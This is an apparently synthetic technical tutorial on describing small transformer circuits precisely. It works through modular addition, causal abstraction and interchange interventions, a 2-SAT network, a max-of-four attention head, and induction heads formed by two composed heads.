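# How to describe a small transformer circuit precisely, with addition as the example

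## How a small transformer computes and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training automatically sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, so a developer can print every number in the network and still not know what method it uses. Researchers try to recover that method, often one circuit at a time. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a stated computation. Describing a circuit mechanistically means stating what each part computes and how the parts combine to produce the output.

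The circuits research programme began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found groups of connected neurons whose weights they could read as simple algorithms, such as one for detecting curves. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

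Elhage and colleagues started with transformers of at most two layers and left out the feed-forward layers, with which they had had much less success. Olah and colleagues give a general reason for studying small circuits. People who understand a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out such predictions mathematically. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that a statement about a few neurons covers far less than one about the behaviour of a whole model.

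### Modular addition

Much of the work on small networks uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A clock face works this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. The inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so there are only p² possible pairs, and an experimenter knows the right answer to each. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113 and tested it on the rest. This section uses the sizes and some of the measurements from that network, and a later section analyzes it in detail.

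### One input, step by step

The network receives three tokens (units of input), the numbers a and b followed by "=", and has to produce (a + b) mod p at the position of the "=". Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p values with a 1 in the entry for that number and 0 everywhere else. We write t_a and t_b for the one-hot vectors of a and b.

The embedding turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers:

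x₀ = W_E t_a + s₀

x₁ = W_E t_b + s₁

x₂ = e + s₂

The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each number, and multiplying it by a number's one-hot vector picks out that number's column. The vector e is the embedding of "=", and s₀, s₁ and s₂ mark the three positions. The vector x₂ is the same for every a and b.

Attention then moves information to the last position. The network has four attention heads, units that carry information from some token positions to others. Each head has its own matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (for query, key, value and output). It first computes a score for each position i:

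scoreᵢ = (W_K xᵢ) · (W_Q x₂)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Many transformers also divide the score by a constant, which the weights can absorb. A function called softmax turns the three scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

Aᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (exp(score₀) + exp(score₁) + exp(score₂))

The head's output h is a weighted mixture of the three vectors, passed through two more matrices:

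h = W_O W_V (A₀x₀ + A₁x₁ + A₂x₂)

The matrices W_Q and W_K thus settle where a head attends (its QK circuit), and W_V and W_O settle what it passes on (its OV circuit). The network adds the outputs of the four heads to the vector that was already at the last position:

y = x₂ + h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + h₃

Next comes the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), with 512 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of y and adds a constant. This sum is its pre-activation. The neuron then applies ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

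m = ReLU(W_in y + b_in), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

The vector m holds the 512 activations, W_in the input weights of all neurons and b_in their constants. A further matrix, W_out, turns the activations back into a vector of 128 numbers, which the network again adds to what was there. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the result into p logits, one score for each possible answer:

f = y + W_out m

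logits = W_U f

The network's answer is the number with the highest logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.7.

### Why contributions add

The vector at each position, from x₂ through y to f, is the residual stream: a running total which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. Since each layer only adds to it, and since W_U is linear, the last equation splits into separate terms:

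logits = W_U x₂ + W_U (h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + h₃) + W_U W_out m

The term W_U x₂ is the direct path from the embedding to the logits. In this network it is constant, because x₂ is constant, so on its own it would give the same answer to every sum. The next term collects the paths that go through one head and then to the logits without passing through a neuron. The last term collects the paths through neurons. The product W_U W_out is the neuron-logit map, W_L, a table of 113 rows and 512 columns. For example, neuron 7 adds exactly its activation m₇ times the entry in row 37 and column 7 to the score of the answer 37.

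Nanda and colleagues measured how much each route matters by cutting routes. When they removed y from the final sum, so that only the neurons reached the logits, accuracy did not change and the loss rose only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. To a good approximation, logits = W_L m. The heads matter because their outputs feed into the neurons. Setting all four head outputs to zero raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than uniform guessing.

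Removing x₂ from y was almost as harmful, with a loss of 19.1. Although x₂ carries no information about the sum, it adds a fixed offset to every neuron's pre-activation, and ReLU is sensitive to offsets.

Pre-activations split like logits, into a part from x₂, a part from each head and the constant. Activations don't split this way, because ReLU applies to the sum of the parts. If one head adds 3 to a pre-activation, another adds −2 and the rest sums to zero, the neuron's activation is 1, while ReLU applied to each head's part separately would give 3 and 0. There is no unique way to divide that 1 between the two heads. This is the main reason neurons are harder to describe than heads.

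The residual stream of a deeper transformer can be split up in the same way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after any layer as the embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward layers have added so far. Most full-size transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which is called layer normalisation, so the contributions separate less cleanly. The addition network has no layer normalisation.

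In these equations, a circuit's nodes are parts such as a head, a neuron or a group of neurons, and its edges are the routes between them. Each edge has a specific matrix. For example, W_in W_O W_V W_E maps the number tokens through one head to the neurons. Nodes can also be combinations of neurons, so the choice of basis matters.

### Bases and waves

A basis is the set of directions used to write a vector as coordinates. Turning the axes of a map by 30 degrees changes a point's coordinates but not its location. Elhage and colleagues point out that no basis of the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get the same outputs. The fifth entry of x₀ therefore has no meaning of its own. The neurons do have a special basis, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and rotating before ReLU gives a different result from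 rotating after it. Researchers call such a basis privileged, though they dispute whether single neurons are the right units for a description.

There is also a choice of basis for the numbers 0 to p − 1. One row of W_E, for example, says how one entry of the embedding changes with the number a. It is a function on 0 to p − 1, and the obvious way to write it is as a list of p values. The alternative is to write it as a sum of waves, which is the idea of Fourier analysis. The available waves are

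cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p), for k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2

where p is an odd number and the frequency k says how many full cycles the wave makes as x goes from 0 to p. Together with a constant these are exactly p functions, as many as there are values in the list, and none of them is a mixture of the others. Any list of p values is therefore a sum of these waves in exactly one way.

Take p = 5 and the list 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, a spike at x = 0. It equals 1 + 2 cos(2πx/5) + 2 cos(4πx/5):

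| x | constant | wave with k = 1 | wave with k = 2 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | −1.618 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.618 | −1.618 | 0 |

The constant is the average of the list. Multiplying the list by a wave value by value, adding up the products and multiplying by 2/p gives that wave's coefficient. For the cosine with k = 1, this is (2/5) × 5 × 1 = 2. The sines have coefficient 0 because the spike is at x = 0. If the spike moves to x = 1, the wave with k = 1 becomes 2 cos(2π(x − 1)/5), which equals 0.618 cos(2πx/5) + 1.902 sin(2πx/5). So a cosine and a sine of the same frequency can together represent a wave of that frequency with any shift.

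An addition network needs something close to this spike. Its logits should be high when c = (a + b) mod p and low otherwise, which is a spike in a + b − c. With all frequencies the spike is exact. With the k = 1 wave alone, the values in the table are 3, 1.618, −0.618, −0.618 and 1.618, so the peak is still in the right place but its neighbours are closer to it in height. A few frequencies can be enough for a network that only has to rank the right answer first.

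Waves also suit this task because they let us describe one frequency at a time. Each term in the sum for the spike contains a, b and c at a single shared frequency. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes this property as the modular addition target being diagonal in the Fourier basis.

A neuron's response to every pair of inputs is a table of p² numbers, or 12,769 for p = 113. If the response depends only on the sum, waves in a + b describe it completely with far fewer numbers. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) counts p − 1 independent waves after the average is removed, which is 112 for p = 113.

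Experiments have found that trained networks often use waves, although nothing above guarantees that they will. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network, with no attention and 512 neurons, on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights, plotted against the number they apply to, fell almost exactly on a single cosine wave, and so did its output weights.

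### Three claims about one network

The claim that the modulo-113 network adds correctly is about its behaviour, which Barez and colleagues define in terms of inputs and outputs, treating the network as a black box. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, ran the published network on all 12,769 possible input pairs, and it got every one right. A stored table of the 12,769 answers would pass the same test, so the test doesn't show how the network computes them.

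The claim that head 0 matters for adding is about the inside of the network. An experimenter can support it by ablation, which means removing or overwriting the head's output and checking whether the loss rises. The jump to 24.3 is evidence of this sort for the four heads taken together. Ablation alone does not show whether a head matters because it carries a to the last position, multiplies two waves, or supplies an offset, as x₂ does.

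A mechanistic description gives the computation itself. For the attention that head 0 pays to a, Nanda and colleagues give the formula

A₀ ≈ 0.5 − 0.26 (cos ωa − cos ωb) − 0.14 (sin ωa − sin ωb), with ω = 2π × 35/113

They also say which weights produce it. Because x₂ never changes, the embedding, key and query matrices reduce to a single number for each token, and those numbers lie close to a wave of frequency 35. They give the error too. The formula reproduces 99.03% of the variation in this attention weight across inputs. For 3 + 10, the formula puts a weight of about 0.62 on the 3, which anyone with a copy of the network can check. In this report, a description is precise only if it includes the formula, the weights and the error.

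Even such a description holds only for a certain range of inputs. Fuentes and colleagues replaced the number embeddings in the same network with continuously varying vectors, most of which correspond to no token, and followed one frequency at a time through the neurons. If the network multiplied waves perfectly, it would map a small circle of these inputs to another circle. It typically produced ellipses, with a median ratio of long to short axis between 1.9 and 2.6, depending on the frequency. The formulas for addition came from the 12,769 real inputs, and they don't establish what the same weights do with inputs in between.

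## What a complete description must state

The claim "the network adds by turning numbers into waves and combining the waves" is true of the modulo-113 network, but it would also be true of a network that used other frequencies or combined the waves in a different layer. To be checkable, a description must state the inputs it covers, the behaviour it explains, the units, the function each unit computes, the part of the network that carries out each step, the size of the error, and what remains unexplained.

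*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turned Nanda and colleagues' analysis of this network into a three-step program and tested it. With its results, we can state the claim precisely as follows, where ωₖ = 2πk/113.

| Item | Precise version |
|---|---|
| Inputs | All pairs a, b from 0 to 112, followed by "="; errors measured on pairs outside the training set |
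| Behaviour | Which answer gets the highest logit (the sizes of the logits are outside the claim) |
| Units | Waves with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, each a linear combination of activations |
| Functions | Step 1: compute cos ωₖa, sin ωₖa, cos ωₖb and sin ωₖb. Step 2: combine them into cos ωₖ(a + b) and sin ωₖ(a + b). Step 3: for every c, add up cos ωₖ(a + b − c) over the five k and pick the c with the largest total |
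| Mapping | Step 1: embedding matrix. Step 2: attention and the input layer of the MLP. Step 3: output layer of the MLP and the unembedding |
| Error | Putting the program's steps in place of the network's parts changed no answer on the test pairs |
| Unexplained | How single neurons carry out step 2, and why the ten wave values read from the network after step 2 fail to match the formulas to one decimal place |

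A description that leaves things out can be impossible to test. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. Palumbo and colleagues sketched how to check that description but did not check it fully, because it left two questions open. The first is how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job. The second is whether the output of another group of heads, which suppresses the repeated name, represents the name itself, its position, or both.

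### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out a program. One changes a variable in the program, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks that both give the same output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9.

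The first step is to write the hypothesis as a program with named variables:

S = x + y

w = z

output = S + w

The description must then state the alignment, which assigns each variable to a location in the network. For example, the alignment might assign S to L₁, a particular set of neurons, and w to L₂.

The test is an interchange intervention. The program computes S = 3 on the input (1, 2, 3) and returns 6. On (4, 5, 6) it computes S = 9. Replacing S with 9 in the first run makes the program return 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then does the same to the network by running it on (4, 5, 6), recording the activations at L₁, and overwriting L₁ with them during a run on (1, 2, 3). If L₁ holds x + y, the network should output 12.

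Other contents of L₁ would lead to other answers:

| What L₁ holds | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (4, 7, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 17 |

The first copy alone doesn't distinguish x from y. The definition therefore requires agreement for every pair of inputs, a million pairs here, and the same for w and L₂. If all pairs agree, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network, and we know both what L₁ encodes and how the network uses it. A probe, a separate model trained to read information off activations, establishes only the encoding. It might detect z at L₁ even if the network never uses z from there.

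The description must include the alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a program and a network agree under all corresponding interventions, this may not determine where the network represents each variable.

Trained networks rarely represent a variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers often rotate the activations before swapping some of the rotated coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation so that the network's answers after a swap match the program's as often as possible. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

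Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this to a real adder. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested seven programs at every layer. Each program had one intermediate variable, which held a single input, the sum of two inputs, or the sum of all three.

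Up to layer 4, x, y and z could be located separately, so the model had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the full sum was left. Between these layers, the programs with a single input or a sum of two inputs were only partly accurate. The program with x + y was more accurate than those with the other two-number sums, probably because attention in GPT-2 only covers the current and earlier positions, so at the position of y the model has access to x but not yet to z.

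The program whose variable is the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, including the layers where no addition had taken place. The swap covered 256 dimensions of the residual stream across all positions, enough to carry over everything the answer depends on. A program can therefore score perfectly while explaining almost nothing, and Pîslar and colleagues call this one trivial. For the middle layers, they used different programs for different inputs and left some inputs without any. Covering more inputs lowered the accuracy, so an accuracy figure means little unless the description also states which inputs it covers.

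*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to such partial matches. It also expressed many other methods in the theory's terms, including activation patching and causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that the description treats as equivalent.

### Four axioms for checking each step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs, but Palumbo and colleagues also require the intermediate steps to match. They cut the network into consecutive parts and the program into the same number of steps. For each cut i, the function αᵢ turns the network's activations into the program's values, and γᵢ turns those values back into activations.

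Write aᵢ for the activations after part i, vᵢ for the program's value after step i, and Hᵢ for step i itself. Each of the four axioms must hold on a share of at least 1 − ε of the inputs:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = vᵢ: the program, run from the start, predicts the state of the network after part i |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)): step i alone predicts the next state from the network's actual previous state |
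| Prefix replaceability | The rest of the network, started from γᵢ(vᵢ), gives the original answer |
| Component replaceability | The rest of the network, started from γᵢ(Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁))), gives the original answer |

The prefix axioms are included because errors can accumulate. If each step fails to match on 1% of inputs, we can guarantee only that a chain of i steps fails on at most i% of them, which is no guarantee after 100 steps. For replaceability, even this weak bound needs extra assumptions.

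The main test case was a transformer that solves a logic problem, 2-SAT. Its input is a formula made of clauses, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂). The transformer must decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. This example is satisfiable because setting x₁ to true makes both clauses true. Palumbo and colleagues used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, so each has at most 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. Their transformer has two layers, with one attention head in the first, four in the second and 512 neurons per MLP. It classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

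They found three steps:

1. The first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, attention goes mainly to that token and the one before it, so the position collects the whole clause.
2. The attention and neurons of the second layer try out assignments. Only 34 of the 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". Each responds mainly to formulas that particular assignments satisfy.
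3. The output weights act as a logical OR. Each of the 34 neurons has such a large weight that one strong activation is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

The neurons in step 2 have two descriptions. In the simple one, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other is a small decision tree, which can also include exceptions. For example, neuron 36 is active in the simple version when the assignment TTFFF (the first two variables true, the others false) satisfies the formula. The tree version also requires that FTFTF not satisfy it.

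With the trees, the values of ε were:

| Axiom | Parsing | Trying assignments | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

These percentages are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. The 0.004% is the upper end when none of the test formulas had a mismatch. The 18.2% is less bad than it looks, because a formula counts as a mismatch even if only one of 34 neurons is wrong.

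The simple version described the neurons incorrectly on 30.9% of formulas, more often than the trees did. But when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the network's own computation with it, the final answer changed on only 0.29% of formulas, compared with 1.28% for the trees. Someone who checked only outputs would therefore have preferred the less accurate description of the neurons, which is the best evidence in the study for also checking the steps.

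One experiment tested what the prefix axioms add by deliberately corrupting the parsing step, replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. The component figures for the two later steps stayed the same, but prefix equivalence rose from 18.2% to 21.2% for the neurons and from 1.28% to 3.15% for the OR.

The translations also affect how good the reported figures look. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but wrote a 2 when translating "active" back into the network. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed the answer on 24.9% of formulas, probably because several moderately active neurons often contribute together. The description treats each neuron as on or off, so it doesn't explain how strongly each one activates.

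The modulo-113 network's perfect score in the first table similarly depends on treating two sets of wave values as equal whenever they lead to the same answers downstream. With plain rounding to one decimal place instead, ε is 1, the worst possible value, for both equivalence axioms at step 2.

### Why the map needs limits

The rotations and translations above are maps between activations and program variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any program for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that

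- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer;
- every output is reachable from some activation in every layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the program's variables;
- the network solves the task.

A contrived program for the three-number sum illustrates the result. It computes P = x − z and then outputs P + y + 2z. We wouldn't expect a network to add this way, but because each input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can still compute P from the activation. Copying P from a run on (9, 5, 6), where it is 3, into a run on (1, 2, 3) makes the program return 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. Some activation makes the network return 11 too, and the map can be built so that its inverse produces that activation. The match comes from the computation in the map and doesn't depend on how the network adds.

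Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the sentence-completion task with two names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task, and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

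One safeguard is to test the map on new material. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data. This safeguard is only partial, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

The usual reply is to restrict which maps between the network and the program are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes this restriction in its definition, so a network implements a program only relative to a stated class of maps, such as the linear ones. The paper describes an earlier experiment on a network that compares two pairs of objects. No grouping of neurons matched the expected program, but a match appeared after a rotation of the activation space.

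Requiring linear maps can also distinguish descriptions that swaps alone cannot. Suppose a network stores 1/x where a description has x. Copying either value from one run to another transfers the same information, so every swap gives matching results. But no linear map turns 1/x into x for more than two positive values of x. Palumbo and colleagues use this kind of example to argue for linear translations, and the translations they use for the modulo-113 network are linear.

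If the map must be linear, it will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. In other cases, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even a linear map can link two unrelated directions. In a language model that picks "is" or "are" correctly, an added neuron could be −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. With no outgoing weights, it can't affect anything. If another direction controls the verb, with −0.5 for "is" and 0.5 for "are", a rotated coordinate halfway between the two directions mixes them. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both values by 1. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and the model writes "are", so by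 the swap test it seems to choose the verb by gender.

Distributed alignment search found such features in existing language models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient, even with a restricted map. In the constructed example, the error is visible in the weights because no path leads from the gender neuron to the verb. This is a good reason to give the weights behind each step as well as the result of the swaps.

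### Ranking kinds of explanation

None of these tests decides how simple or how general a description should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take criteria for this from the philosophy of science. To count as mechanistic at all, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. Among explanations that qualify, they give most weight to three virtues:

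- **Simplicity**, for which they offer several measures, such as the number of entities or the length of the description.
- **Fruitfulness**, meaning success on data that was not available when the explanation was made.
- **Being hard to vary**. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit raises log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E. An extra clause that fixes one failure must improve accuracy by more than it adds in complexity.

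They then compare four methods. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups. It is testable and can be simple, but it fails as a mechanistic explanation because it doesn't trace a causal chain. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, do well on accuracy and testability but are too easy to vary, since researchers can keep adding features, some of which barely affect the output. Circuits based on causal abstraction are accurate, causal and testable, but researchers mostly study them one at a time, with few general laws and little attention to the parts that circuits share.

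Compact proofs are the best of these methods. They use an explanation of the network to prove a bound on its performance, and a good explanation makes the proof short and the bound tight. However, they only evaluate explanations produced by other methods, and nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

The ranking rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own rubric and applies to methods. It is harder to use on two descriptions of the same circuit because, as they acknowledge, the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. In the 2-SAT network, trees with more than four leaves predicted the neurons hardly any better, so the extra leaves did not justify the added complexity. The choice between trees and simple lists is less clear, because the lists are shorter and preserve more of the network's answers, but the trees better predict which neurons are active.

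## Describing attention heads

A head's QK circuit determines where it attends, and its OV circuit determines what it writes. Multiplying out the weight matrices turns each circuit into a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. In a one-layer network, these two tables describe the head almost completely. In deeper networks, earlier heads change what later heads read, so a description has to cover several heads together.

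### From weights to tables

Call the position that receives information the destination, d, and a position it can attend to the source, i. The score from the earlier equations can be rearranged as

scoreᵢ = (W_K xᵢ) · (W_Q x_d) = xᵢᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q x_d

where the raised T means swapping rows and columns. In the first layer, x is a token's embedding plus a position vector. Leaving position aside for now, xᵢ = W_E tᵢ and x_d = W_E t_d, so

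scoreᵢ = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q W_E) t_d

The product in brackets is the QK circuit written out in tokens. Since tᵢ and t_d are one-hot vectors, they pick out the entry in the source token's row and the destination token's column. In the modulo-113 network the destination is always "=", so only one column matters.

The head's direct effect on the logits is

W_U h = Σᵢ Aᵢ (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tᵢ

The product in brackets is the OV circuit written in terms of tokens. Its column for a source token lists how much the head changes each output's logit if it attends only to that token.

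Elhage and colleagues justify reading the two tables separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only network once to record each head's attention weights, then running it again with the attention weights fixed at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

Together, the tables describe how a source, a destination and an output token interact, which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind", as in "keep … in mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it will also promote the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because what the head writes depends only on the source token, so attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", whether the destination is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found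 such errors in one-layer models.

The tables have practical limits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries. Entries in different columns of the QK table also can't be compared directly, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to a whole column leaves the attention weights unchanged.

One way to summarise an OV table is by whether it copies, meaning that each token raises its own logit. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying using the table's eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens that the table only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. But a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy, so it is still necessary to check the entries.

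### A head that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head, no neurons and a 32-dimensional residual stream, and gives its answer at the last position. Their average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs was 99.92%.

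The equations here must include position again. The destination is always the last position, so its position vector is constant and we can add it to the embedding of the last number. We can also add the average of the four position vectors to the embeddings of the source numbers. The score then has two parts, one from a 64 × 64 table indexed by last number and source number, and one from a 64 × 4 table indexed by last number and source position. When Gross and colleagues set the second part to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The order of the numbers therefore hardly affects attention.

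They simplified the 64 × 64 table with a singular value decomposition. This writes a table as a sum of terms, each made of one number (the singular value), a list with an entry for each row and a list with an entry for each column. Across the 151 models, the first singular value was about 7,800 and the second about 13, with an average ratio of about 620. One term is therefore enough for a good approximation, which is what "close to rank one" means:

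scoreᵢ ≈ 7,800 × u(last number) × v(number at i) / √32

The models divide scores by √32, the square root of the head's dimension. The list u is nearly constant, at about 0.1243, so the last number has little influence on where the head attends. The list v rises with the source number. The constants multiply to about 171, and the score rises by 1.236 on average when the source number rises by 1, so v must rise by about 0.0072 per step. Because softmax exponentiates scores, each step multiplies the attention weight by exp(1.236) ≈ 3.44:

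Aᵢ ≈ 3.44^(number at i) / (sum of the same expression over all four positions)

For the input 38, 41, 40, 36, this gives:

| Number | Score relative to 41 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | −3.708 | 0.0245 | 0.019 |
| 41 | 0 | 1 | 0.759 |
| 40 | −1.236 | 0.2905 | 0.221 |
| 36 | −6.180 | 0.0021 | 0.002 |

The OV table then copies the attended number by raising its logit above the others, by 21.68 on average. If the lead were exactly 21.68 for every number, the logit for 41 would exceed the logit for 40 by 21.68 × (0.759 − 0.221) ≈ 11.7, and the model would answer 41.

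The direct path from the last number to the logits adds little. Its entries have an average size of about 2.5 and mostly favour larger answers, whatever the last number is. This fits the task because larger numbers are more often the maximum.

The description fails for small numbers. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, attending to a number from 0 to 5 does not raise that number's own logit the most. This matters only when all four numbers are at most 5, which is true of 1,296 inputs, or 0.008%. Across the 151 models the cutoff averages 6.6, so about seven numbers are affected, and inputs containing only those numbers make up (7/64)⁴, or 0.014%, of the total (the paper prints 0.012%). The average error rate is 0.08%, so most mistakes must have another cause.

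The formula suggests that attention can split almost evenly between the largest number and the others combined. For 41, 40, 40, 40, it gives the 41 a weight of 0.534 and the three 40s a combined 0.466, and the lead in logits shrinks to about 1.5. If the score rose by less than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from 40 to 41, the 40s would together get more attention than the 41. The rise of 1.236 is only an average, and in the full table attention favours large numbers more sharply for some last numbers than for others.

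The OV table also lacks a short explanation, so the best description of this half of the head is still close to the table itself. The table has 64 columns but passes through 32 dimensions, so it can't be an exact copying table, with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of their accuracy proofs that deals with it.

### Two heads in sequence

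A first-layer head scores each source token independently of the other tokens before it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) shows the consequence on a simplified version of indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. With a single head, the QK table was almost uniform and the OV table copied names. The model gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5 because it could not distinguish the correct name from the other.

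In a model with more than one layer, heads can use the output of heads in earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three forms of composition, depending on whether the earlier output enters the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. With V-composition, the pair acts like one additional head whose OV circuit is the product of the two heads' OV circuits.

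Induction heads use K-composition to continue repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the logit of B. For example, given the text "Ana Ruiz met Ben . Ana", with one token per word, the model should predict "Ruiz".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before. Write P for its OV circuit, W_O W_V. Leaving out position vectors and other heads, the residual stream at position j becomes

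xⱼ = W_E tⱼ + P W_E tⱼ₋₁

so each position now carries information about its own token and the previous one. When the second head computes its scores from this stream, one of the resulting terms is

tⱼ₋₁ᵀ (W_Eᵀ Pᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q W_E) t_d

This is a QK table again, but its row belongs to the token before the source position. If its diagonal entries are large, the score is high wherever the previous token equals the current token:

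| Position | Token | Previous token | Same as the current "Ana"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana | none | no |
| 1 | Ruiz | Ana | yes |
| 2 | met | Ruiz | no |
| 3 | Ben | met | no |
| 4 | . | Ben | no |
| 5 | Ana | . | no |

The head attends to position 1, and its OV circuit copies the token there ("Ruiz"). Elhage and colleagues write the term as Id ⊗ A ⊗ W. Id keeps the destination's information in place, A is the attention pattern that moves the source's information by one token, and W is the table that compares the two.

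*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tested its explanation of induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The matching table and the OV table also had strongly positive eigenvalues, as they should if the explanation is correct. A later correction fixed one diagram that a software bug had affected. The previous-token head was still as important, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head mechanism is therefore the minimal version, and trained networks can add to it.

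In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form during training. For a simplified transformer and task, they proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space, and observed that three of these account for the induction head's appearance.

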